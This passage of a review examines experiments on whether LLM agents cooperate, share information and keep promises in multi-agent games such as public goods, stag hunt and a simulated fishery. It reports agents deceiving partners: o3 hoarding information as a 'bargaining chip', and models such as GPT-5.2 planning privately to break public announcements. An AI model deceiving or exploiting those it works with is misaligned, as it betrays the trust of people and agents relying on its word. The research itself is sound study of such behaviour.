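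A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits every finished task completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that total, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% of it.

A low score could mean that the agents would not share, or that they were bad at asking for what they needed and handing in the work. Yadav and colleagues separated the two by automating one half of the exchange at a time. In one version the software sends out all the necessary requests, and the model decides whether to answer them. In the other, the software answers every request truthfully, and the model only has to ask and submit. The scores are percentages of what the simple program achieves:

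| Model | Model does everything | Requests automated (tests sharing) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When requests are answered automatically, o3 asks and submits almost perfectly, so its problem is clearly with sharing. GPT-4.1-mini fails mostly because it cannot do the task.

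The o3-mini model scored 50% when it did everything itself, but only 17% when software took over half of the work by sending requests automatically. If it had a fixed reluctance to share, automatic requests should not have lowered its score. In the ordinary runs, it also sent pieces amounting to 95% of the requests it received. Automatic requests go out every round to the listed holders, so o3-mini may have received many more requests and answered only some of them. The test measures sharing under that load, which isn't quite the same as willingness to share.

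The agents' private notes support the diagnosis for o3, which seems to have treated a shared job as a negotiation. In 39% of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip", though the game has no market. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes. Either a small payment or plainer instructions partly corrected o3's behavior. When Yadav and colleagues paid senders $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output nearly tripled to about 100 tasks. Instructions that spelled out the best procedure raised its output by 83%.

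General ability did not predict performance across the eight models tested. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but o3-mini did better than the stronger o3, so a more capable model does not always cooperate better.

### Do models respond to the stakes and to each other?

High cooperation is not always a good sign either, because a model that contributes out of habit looks the same as one that contributes because it benefits from doing so, until somebody changes the incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) changed the incentives in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability p.

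If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. These payoffs are equal when the risk p is ½, so a group that cares only about average payoffs should contribute nothing when the risk is lower and exactly 120 units in total when it is higher.

Groups of GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed close to 20 units per player whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. In the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

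Strong dislike of risk could justify paying when the risk is 10%, but nothing in the payoffs justifies paying when it is zero, because the money then protects nobody. Four of the five models still paid between 18 and 37 units each at zero risk, while GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing. When Huynh and colleagues asked in a separate prompt which strategy was worth more at a given risk, several models answered correctly, but their contributions hardly changed with the answer.

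Part of this behaviour arose because the original prompt didn't state the player's goal. Adding a sentence to say that only the player's own final payment mattered cut Claude Haiku's contribution at zero risk from about 20 units to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4. Even with that sentence, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at 10% risk (8 units) to the full share at 90%.

The study's title slightly overstates the case about partners. Huynh and colleagues also placed one model among five scripted players who always gave 0, always gave 2 or always gave 4. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, and risk explained almost none. The models reacted to the other players, but rarely in the way that earned the most. When the others always give 4, the target is certain to be met and a model does best by contributing nothing,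 yet every model contributed something. Qwen and Grok kept contributing after their contributions could no longer affect the pool's outcome.

Language models can respond much more strongly to a partner's behavior in a two-player game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a mean cooperation score of 91.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 when the partner played generously, and 17.7 when the partner played an extortionate strategy.

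In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, the score was also higher with partners who had a good reputation (61.9) than with partners who had a bad one (41.5).

Habits that work among copies of one model can fail when different models play together. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target by giving exactly 2 units each per round. When one Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round and the others had not given extra to cover the shortfall.

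GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are the newest models in any of these studies. Both are models that a company might run in large numbers. The baseline level of cooperation for the most capable models of late 2026 is still unknown.

### Have the models memorised the games?

Language models learn from text, and many textbooks discuss the prisoner's dilemma. A model may therefore recognise the game and repeat what people usually write about it, perhaps that defection is the rational choice or that tit-for-tat wins tournaments. Its play would then reveal little about how it behaves in a dilemma that isn't labelled as one.

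Researchers usually disguise the game as a precaution. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) called the choices blue and yellow and never named the game. Four of their five small models still cooperated more than people, who cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. But blue always meant cooperation and was always listed first, so Qwen 2.5, which chose blue in every round, may have been cooperating or just picking the first option. The prompt also told the models that they were human.

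Affonso controlled for option order by giving the options random letters and shuffling them. But the payoffs were still 5, 3, 1 and 0, the most familiar numbers in the literature, so a model could recognise the game without any names. Affonso also planned to test different cover stories, but did not run them on a large scale.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, offers evidence that some models recall how to play from the type of game. People's contributions decline over a ten-round public goods game, but those of Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose at every size tested. The models cooperated more when the prompt described a game without a fixed end, as the theory of repeated games recommends, but they did not defect in the last round even when told it was the last. Teo concludes that they respond to the type of game rather than reasoning through the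 particular one. That may not hold for newer models, since Gemini 3 Pro does defect in the last round, although it could also be recalling that strategy from textbooks.

Changes that leave the game's logic alone are a better test of memorisation than new names. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should make no difference in theory, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports, from 12,000 pairings in five languages, that it changes how much models cooperate, by amounts that depend on the model and the language. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, populations of 50 GPT-4o agents followed strategies written as prompts, which spread and mutated over 100 generations. Populations with Hindi prompts drifted towards defection, while those with English prompts kept a balanced mix. A model that recognised the abstract game and recalled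 one answer to it should not be affected by payoff scale or prompt language. Surface details evidently matter, but it is unclear from these results whether they do so by triggering different memories.

Wording explains only part of this behaviour, however. When Huynh and colleagues replaced phrases such as "climate account" and "disaster" with neutral ones, most models still paid at zero risk. The information-sharing task of Yadav and colleagues is not a standard textbook game, yet o3 still bargained in it. Memorisation therefore cannot fully explain how the models behave. Even where it plays a part, the habit is real, because a model that has learned from textbooks to defect will also defect in its job if the job resembles the textbook games. Laboratory games cannot establish which jobs resemble them closely enough for this to happen.

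Llama-3.3-70B's baseline cooperation varies widely between studies. It was the most generous contributor in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, and in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma it cooperated almost without exception once it could see a past round. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% after its partner had defected. The studies used different games, opponents and prompts, any of which could explain the variation. An experiment on messages therefore needs its own control without messages, using the same model, prompt, payoffs and visible history, because the error from using another study's rate could be larger than any plausible effect of communication.

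## When does conversation bring language agents to cooperate?

The most direct way to test the effect of conversation is to run the same agents with and without it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this in GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a natural resource for up to twelve months. The models are old and their scores are outdated, but few other experiments both let agents talk freely about a commons and include a control without conversation.

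### A shared lake

In the fishery version of GovSim, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then talk for as long as the simulation allows. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody catches anything again. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

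Since the fish double each month, the group can take half the stock each month without shrinking it. From a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent, so each agent gets 120 tons over the year. If every agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40, and in the third month the agents take everything. Each ends the year with 32 tons. If they take 20 each at the start, the lake is empty after a month.

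Restraint can benefit even a selfish agent. If the other four take 10 tons each, an agent that grabs the remaining 60 at once gets half as much as it would by taking 10 a month for a year. But restraint is pointless if the others are about to empty the lake, so an agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, as in a stag hunt.

In GovSim, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6 and Qwen-110B in 3. Most of the weaker models took everything in the first month. Conversation could not have prevented this, because the first discussion comes after the first harvest.

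Piatti and colleagues tested the effect of removing discussion only on the four models that had survived more than a tenth of the time. Without the discussion phase, those agents exceeded the sustainable limit 22% more often. This figure doesn't measure how much they took.

GPT-4-turbo sorted the agents' remarks into categories, and a human checker agreed with its detailed labels 72% of the time. About 54% of the remarks were negotiation, such as persuading others or looking for a consensus, and 45% shared information or proposed solutions. Only 1% were excuses or threats of punishment. The paper's introduction gives different figures, 62% for negotiation and 21% for the extra overuse. In most conversations, the agents settled on a catch limit at or below the sustainable one. As an agent, GPT-4-turbo often argued for catches below the sustainable limit, and agents that had taken too much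 tended to avoid discussing it.

### A promise or a number?

When agents agree on a limit, each learns what the others intend, and any agent that has not worked out the sustainable catch learns what it is. The second effect may be the larger one in GovSim. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest alone, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time.

Another experiment by Piatti and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival rose by four months on average, and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. They present the sentence as a prompt to moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind. It may prompt such reasoning, but it also tells the agent the sustainable limit, so the agent doesn't have to calculate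 it. Testing a version with the moral question but no number would help to separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of knowing the limit.

Talk had some influence over a selfish agent in one test. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch, then cut back after the others discussed it with the newcomer. Even so, adding the newcomer reduced the share of runs that lasted the year from 53% to 33%, and the average catch from 66 units to 35.

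In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per set-up and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. They confirmed that large models could sustain the lake on their own, while smaller ones needed the added sentence. They also tested mixed groups, one with four copies of DeepSeek-V3 and one of GPT-4o-mini, the other with two of DeepSeek-V3 and three of GPT-4o-mini. The stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave more like it. It is hard to tell whether it did so by argument or by example, since every agent also saw every catch. Curvo and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with silent agents, so the 22% figure is still based on four models from 2024.

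### One word before the hunt

GovSim agents can say anything, so it is difficult to know which part of the conversation helped. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) allowed agents only one word.

The game is a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag escapes, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3. Hunting the stag therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance that all three others will join exceeds 30%. If the others decide independently, each must be more than about 67% likely to hunt the stag, because 0.67 cubed is roughly 0.30.

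A hare is worth 3 points whatever the others do, so Aumann's objection to promises in a stag hunt does not apply. In theory, this makes the game about as favourable to cheap talk as a stag hunt can be.

Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played three rounds together. Without messages, they never caught a stag. When each could first broadcast a single word, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In groups of two pairs from the same model family, cooperation was 52.2% without messages and 100% with them. The agents quickly settled on the obvious word, "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, probably because they do not name an action.

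The abstract of the conference version, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), has 48.3% instead of 96.7%. The higher figure is better supported. The full text of the preprint uses it throughout, including in the results table, and *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), which shares Lahlou as an author, repeated it three months after the conference version appeared. The lower figure is also almost exactly half of the higher one (29 in 60 against 29 in 30), which looks more like a change of denominator than a different experimental result.

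Even so, 96.7% is probably too optimistic as a general estimate. El Mir and colleagues ran the same game with the same four models for five rounds, with the randomness in the models' answers set to zero. All four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds (margin of error ±13 points). Individual agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 85% in the last. Because one hare hunter is enough to ruin the hunt, even a small drop in individual cooperation can make many hunts fail.

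The comparison with silence has a weakness too, because the prompts differed. The silent agents were asked to consider "the risk of coordination failure", while agents choosing a word were told to send a message that would help them coordinate with the others. Some of the improvement may come from this encouragement to use the channel well. The encouragement seems unlikely to account for a jump from zero to 77% or more, but a silent control with the same encouragement would resolve the question.

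### When contributing costs something

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried messages in a public goods game, where, unlike in a stag hunt, a selfish player prefers to let the others pay. Four players receive 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep, and afterwards they can punish each other, spending one token to take three from another player. The results with two different multipliers were:

| Multiplier | Messages? | Share contributed | Average total payoff |
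|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the game is not a social dilemma. With four players and a multiplier of 4.0, each token put in the pot becomes four, and one of the four goes back to the player who contributed it. If the others give everything, a player ends the round with 80 tokens whether they give everything or nothing. A player therefore has no reason to free-ride and takes no risk by contributing. The players only have to settle on the option that is best for the group, and the threat of punishment gives them a further reason to choose it.

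The same applies to the test with more advanced models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o1-preview went from 0% cooperation without messages to 100% with them, but only at the multiplier of 4.0. Without messages, the models had been passing up money they could have earned at no cost to themselves. Communication corrected this, which is useful, but there was no conflict of interest to overcome.

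With a multiplier of 1.6, agents face a real dilemma because each gets back less from its own contribution than it puts in. In this setting, talk raised contributions by 23 percentage points, but payoffs fell by nearly a third. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute this to the exploitation and punishment of agents that signalled good intentions.

The payoffs suggest a more mundane explanation, which is that the games with messages were probably shorter than the games without. Full contribution at the higher multiplier pays 80 tokens a round, or 800 over the ten rounds that Madmoun and Lahlou describe, but the reported total for games with messages is 480, exactly six rounds' worth. The silent games must have lasted longer than six rounds. At the lower multiplier, players who contribute 48% of their tokens earn about 25.8 a round before any punishment, or 155 over six rounds, and the reported average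 for silent games is 184.4.

If the games with messages lasted six rounds and those without lasted ten, players were better off with messages, earning an average of 21.3 per round at 1.6, compared with 18.4 without. Punishment would have cost each player around 7 tokens a round in both conditions, which also counts against the idea that friendly agents were punished more. These round counts are inferred, but because the games may have differed in length, the fall in total payoff from 184 to 128 is not reliable evidence that talk does harm. The rise in contributions doesn't depend on the number of rounds in the same way, but contributions usually decline as a game goes on, so a shorter game could slightly inflate the increase.

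The baseline also varies. Another part of the same study used the silent game at 1.6 as a control, and the average payoff there was 211.7 tokens, 27 more than in the table. That part tested written lessons. Claude Opus 4.1 summarised earlier, shorter games, in which defection had often been profitable, and the players read its advice before the main game. Their average payoff dropped to 153.6. When the lessons were bland remarks such as "Consider your options carefully", it was 251.1. The content of the text evidently mattered, and simply having some text to read may have mattered too.

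### Does it matter what the message says?

In a September 2026 study, Lorè and colleagues found that agents cooperated more with messages than without. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, the stag hunt and harmony (also called the prisoner's delight). Each game had six cover stories, from business to friendship, and 100 pairs of agents played ten rounds in every condition, about 19,200 pairs in all. In the condition with messages, agents exchanged one short sentence before each round.

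The main measure was steadiness, meaning how rarely an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, 71 became significantly steadier with messages, and five, all using the stories about friends or colleagues, became less steady.

A switching rate above one half is odd, because an agent choosing by coin toss would switch only half the time. Two of the models were alternating between cooperation and defection: more than 90% of the silent Qwen agents and 83% of the Granite agents changed their action after every round, even in the harmony game, where there is never a reason to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that alternate in step get 3 points each when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, for an average of 2. The silent Qwen agents averaged 1.98. With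 messages, they mostly stopped alternating and averaged 2.87.

That matters a good deal for how to read the rise in cooperation. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices without messages and with them:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 → 91 | 50 → 92 | 48 → 92 | 50 → 94 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48 → 76 | 50 → 81 | 57 → 86 | 53 → 85 |
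| Gemma 2 9B | 72 → 82 | 70 → 82 | 91 → 92 | 93 → 94 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70 → 80 | 77 → 83 | 87 → 86 | 86 → 86 |

Qwen and Granite improved about as much in the harmony game as in the prisoner's dilemma, so their gains had little to do with resolving a conflict of interest. Gemma and Falcon barely changed in harmony and the stag hunt, where they already cooperated most of the time, but gained between 6 and 12 points in the two games with a temptation to exploit a cooperative partner. Those gains are a better estimate of how much a sentence of cheap talk helps in a dilemma for small models without the alternating habit.

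The cooperative option was always labelled A and listed first, so a model that settles on A may just be choosing the first option. This is a serious concern for Qwen and Granite, but less so for Gemma and Falcon, because a preference for the letter A would not by itself produce larger gains in some games than in others.

To find out whether the content of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues went back to recorded games and changed only the text that an agent read just before it acted. In some versions they replaced the partner's sentence with unrelated statements that began "The sky is blue. Grass is green." They presented these either as stray text or as a message from the partner, and calculated from the model's probabilities how likely it was to switch. The figures show the reduction in switching, in percentage points, compared with no text at all, so a negative number means that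 the text made the agent less steady:

| Text before the decision | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text as partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

Content clearly mattered for Qwen, which was 21 points steadier after a real message than after nonsense from the same apparent source. Stray text about the colour of the sky still had more than half the effect of a real message on Qwen, and it worked as well as a real message on Falcon. The latest message did not help Gemma or Granite, although Granite's switching fell by 73.5 points over whole games with messages. Granite's improvement must have come from something that built up over the game, perhaps the earlier messages or the sentences it had written itself. Nonsense from a partner made all four models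 less steady, so they were not treating messages as filler.

How Qwen and Falcon internally represent a message as friendly or selfish also seems to affect what they do. Lorè and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated the two kinds of message, and removed it whenever the agent chose an action. In Qwen, removing it at one of the later layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. They did not remove a random direction for comparison. The two kinds of message also favour different actions, so the direction may represent the intended move as much as the meaning of the words.

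### Can talk hold selfish play in place?

The stability measure gives an agent that defects in all ten rounds the same score as one that always cooperates. Lorè and Heydari (2026) accepted this in an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*. They deliberately put stability ahead of payoffs, arguing that agents have to be predictable before anyone can reliably make them cooperative.

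In the larger study, the agents' behavior mostly settled into steady cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection fell from 25.1% of rounds to 8.2%, and mutual cooperation rose from 42.2% to 72.3%. Payoffs rose in all four games. Mutual defection fell partly because, again, agents stopped alternating between cooperation and defection, and two agents that alternate in step defect together every other round.

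Talk could still entrench selfishness in some pairs of agents. Lorè and colleagues gave agents one of two stock messages, which declared an intention either to seek mutual benefit or to get the highest possible score, along with a record of the partner either cooperating or defecting in the previous round. When the partner had cooperated, the selfish message made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch actions than the friendly one did. When the partner had defected, it made Gemma 24.3 points less likely to switch. Granite reacted in the same way. Both models were steadier when the partner's words matched its behaviour, even if the words and behaviour were selfish. The calculation doesn't show which action they stuck to, but a model responding to an openly selfish partner is more likely to settle into defection than cooperation. Some pairs may have done so, since 8.2% of rounds still ended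 in mutual defection.

### How well the theory does

The theory of cheap talk holds in the easy case, where players want the same outcome, fear only that the others will not join in, and cannot gain by lying. One word is then nearly enough to bring them to cooperate. The people in Manchester behaved similarly when their safe choice paid a fixed amount.

None of these designs properly tests Aumann's objection on language agents. The objection applies to the stag hunt of Lorè and colleagues, but Gemma and Falcon already cooperated in nearly nine rounds out of ten without messages, which left little room for messages to increase cooperation. The results for Qwen and Granite mostly reflect the end of alternation. The prompts also told agents not to disclose what they were going to do, so they could not make the promise that Aumann thought worthless.

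In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma and Falcon cooperated about ten percentage points more often after exchanging messages, even though they had been told not to announce their moves. The players did not know when the game would end, so mutual cooperation was a possible equilibrium, and a friendly message may have made a partner seem more likely to cooperate. In snowdrift, a player who expects the other to dig does better by staying in the car, at least in a single round, yet messages made both models dig more.

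Results from the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 fit the selfish theory worst. The prompt specified ten rounds, so selfish players should have contributed nothing, with or without messages. They also should not have punished anyone, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. The agents contributed almost half their tokens without messages and more after talking, much as people do.

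In the fishery, messages may have helped by conveying a fact about the lake. This case is most like that of the job applicant and the employer. An agent that has worked out the sustainable catch has good reason to share it truthfully, since it loses income if the others miscalculate. Sharing such facts should help less as models get better at arithmetic, but agents will still need to know what the others intend.

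All of these agents met the same partners repeatedly, so even a selfish one could have a reason to keep its word. The hardest test would be a prisoner's dilemma played once after a free conversation, as the Amsterdam students played it. A language model that cooperated there because it had promised to would gain nothing from keeping its promise.

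## When does conversation fail or leave agents worse off?

Conversation usually helps language agents. The one large loss attributed to it so far, in Madmoun and Lahlou's punishment game, may appear only because the games being compared had different lengths. Experiments that compare what agents announce with what they do, or that change who can hear whom, provide better evidence of harm.

### Assigned promises

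*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep their promises in games played only once, where they can't be punished in a later round for breaking them. The study covered nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and six games with three to five players. Each prompt gave the rules, the model's own announcement and the other players' announcements, then asked for the model's real choice. The other players existed only as numbers in the prompt. On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

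Some of these deviations do no harm. Suppose three fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. The model has announced a catch of 2 and the others have announced 4 each, so if everyone keeps their word, the total is 10 and the lake collapses. If the model catches 1 instead, it saves the lake and still earns a fish, so the deviation is win-win. If it catches 0, it saves the lake for the others but earns nothing, so the deviation is altruistic. But if the model had announced 1, the lake would have been safe, and catching 2 would have been sabotage because it would have destroyed everyone's catch, including the model's own.

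A selfish deviation, which benefits the model but hurts the group, is easier to see in the public goods game. Three players have 5 tokens each, and the game multiplies their contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally. If all three promise to contribute everything and do so, each ends with 7.5 tokens. If one player breaks the promise and keeps all 5 tokens while the others contribute theirs, that player ends with 10.

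| Deviation | Model's own payoff | Group | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better off | 19.3% |

The sorting assumes that everyone else keeps their word, so deviations labeled "win-win" can leave everyone worse off if more than one player deviates. In the volunteer's dilemma, one of the six games, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, each player gets −5. Suppose two of three players have promised to volunteer. If only one backs out, that player gains 1 and the others lose nothing, so either deviation counts as win-win. If both back out, all three players get −5.

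The overall rate of 56.6% should be compared with the rate for a model that ignores its assigned announcement. Such a model's choice would differ from the announcement half the time in a game with two actions, and five times in six in a game with six. Three of the games have two actions and three have six, so the average would be 66.7%, whatever the model chose. GPT-5-mini matched this benchmark in every game, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash came close. The announcements had little or no effect on what these three models chose, so their rates don't reflect a particular preference for lying.

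The theory predicts this of a selfish player in a one-shot dilemma, but it doesn't predict that other models would be constrained by their announcements. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in the public goods game. It may have been honest, or it may just have repeated the number in its prompt, since it also stuck to its announcements in a game where departing from them would often have helped it and hurt nobody.

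Shi and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. In about half the cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. In another 4%, it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any departure from it, and in 30% it acknowledged the change in neutral terms. Only 16% of cases included references to lying or breaking a promise, or strategic reasoning about the announcements. The share that never mentioned the announcement was 83% for GPT-5-mini but 19% for Qwen3-235B.

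Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models were maximising payoffs without reflection rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. The evidence is fairly weak, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. The apparently deliberate cases are also doubtful. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced a catch of 0 "to encourage others to catch more", but the experimenters had chosen that announcement.

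The study's main limit is that the models never made the promises themselves. They only read in a prompt that they had, and people's reluctance to break their word may depend on having given it. Shi and colleagues argued that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it had made, and they soon had a chance to test this.

### Promises of their own

The follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, with 20 runs for each set-up. In every round each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

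The share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. The 0% was Claude's, in a game where each player picks an effort level and the lowest effort determines everyone's reward. A promise of high effort is self-committing in this game, because if the other players believe it, the player who made it does best by keeping it. All five Claude agents gave full effort in every round.

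In the diner's dilemma, which is harder, five diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish is worth 5 to the diner and costs 2, while an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish, yet everyone ends up with 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one.

| Model | Announcements broken | Average payoff | Usual behaviour |
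|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 2.00 | Announced cheap, ordered expensive |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 2.00 | After the first round, mostly announced expensive and ordered it |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 2.99 | Announced expensive, ordered cheap |

In theory, a selfish player wants to look more cooperative than it is. GPT-5.2 behaved this way, and so did Claude in the first round, when every agent promised to order cheaply and none did. Claude was mostly honest after that, but this didn't improve anyone's payoff. Llama's behaviour makes no sense for a selfish player, because its agents cooperated almost perfectly while giving each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5. How often agents break their word is therefore a poor guide to how well the group does.

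The public goods game had a similar split. Claude and GPT-5.2 both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and very few by the last. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00, the payoff when nobody contributes, to 6.07, while GPT-5.2's finished at 5.03. GPT-5.2's agents had therefore mainly learned to announce truthfully that they would keep their tokens.

Where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in their private plans. Shi and colleagues call these breaches premeditated. But the planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested to the agent that the two could differ. The agent also saw its plan again before acting, which made it more likely to follow the plan.

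A more damaging failure occurred in groups that mixed models. One Llama agent dining with four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 against their 2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treat them as non-binding. That can't be the full explanation, because when two Llama agents dined with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT-5.2 agents 1.53.

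### One agent that always lies

An agent that believes what it hears can at least learn from experience. El Mir and colleagues tested this by making one player in their four-player stag hunt a simple script that always broadcast "stag" but always hunted a hare. The other three players were language models that could see every earlier message, action and payoff.

No group could catch a stag, because a stag hunt needs all four players and the script never joined in. The models chose to hunt the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. The second-round choices are the informative result, because by then the models knew the script had not joined in.

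Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-V3 nearly always switched to hunting hares for the rest of the game, and earned 2.42 points a round. That is about the best a player can do after trusting the liar once, since one round at 0 points and four at 3 average 2.4. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B mostly kept hunting the stag and earned 0.45 points a round. After four failed hunts, Qwen described the latest round of friendly messages as a sign of "a growing trust among the players".

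El Mir and colleagues call the gap an "alignment tax", suggesting that training models to be cooperative may make them easy to exploit. As they acknowledge, their data can't show that training causes the gap, because the models differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to hunting hares in all 17 of its games in a four-player line-up. GPT-4o switched too, and in 8 of 13 games in that line-up it hunted hares before anyone had betrayed it. Both models were less consistent in larger groups.

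Qwen's persistence was not really generous either, because the others earned the same from hares whatever it did. The liar therefore gained nothing by lying. The theory of cheap talk predicts no such liar among selfish players, and a selfish player would not keep believing one, but a faulty or malicious agent could easily lie this way. A subtler liar hunted the stag half the time, and the group still caught it in 12% of rounds. This liar earned 2.64 a round against the others' 2.37, though with only 20 games the difference could easily be chance.

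### Who hears the message

El Mir and colleagues also removed the liar and restricted which messages each player could see. In a ring, players saw only their two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central player saw every message and the others saw only the central player's message. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four players hunted the stag.

| Messages visible | Agents told about the limits | Agents not told |
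|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Mostly the central player's (star) | 0% | 80% |

Losing a message did little harm unless the agents knew about it. El Mir and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows of unseen players starts to worry about what they intend. That worry is sensible in a stag hunt, where theory predicts some caution. The agents who weren't told succeeded because they didn't know that any messages were missing.

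The size of the effect is uncertain because the prompts differed in other ways. Agents who learned of the limits also read a suggestion to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts left out the number of players. Even when every message was visible, results under the two versions differed by 30 points, so wording alone can matter a good deal.

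Delayed messages can also reduce cooperation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) varied the message delay in a simulated prisoner's dilemma. As the delay grew, agents began to exploit partners who were slow to respond, without being told to. Very long delays made these cycles of exploitation rarer, so mutual cooperation was lowest at intermediate delays.

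### Public promises and private deals

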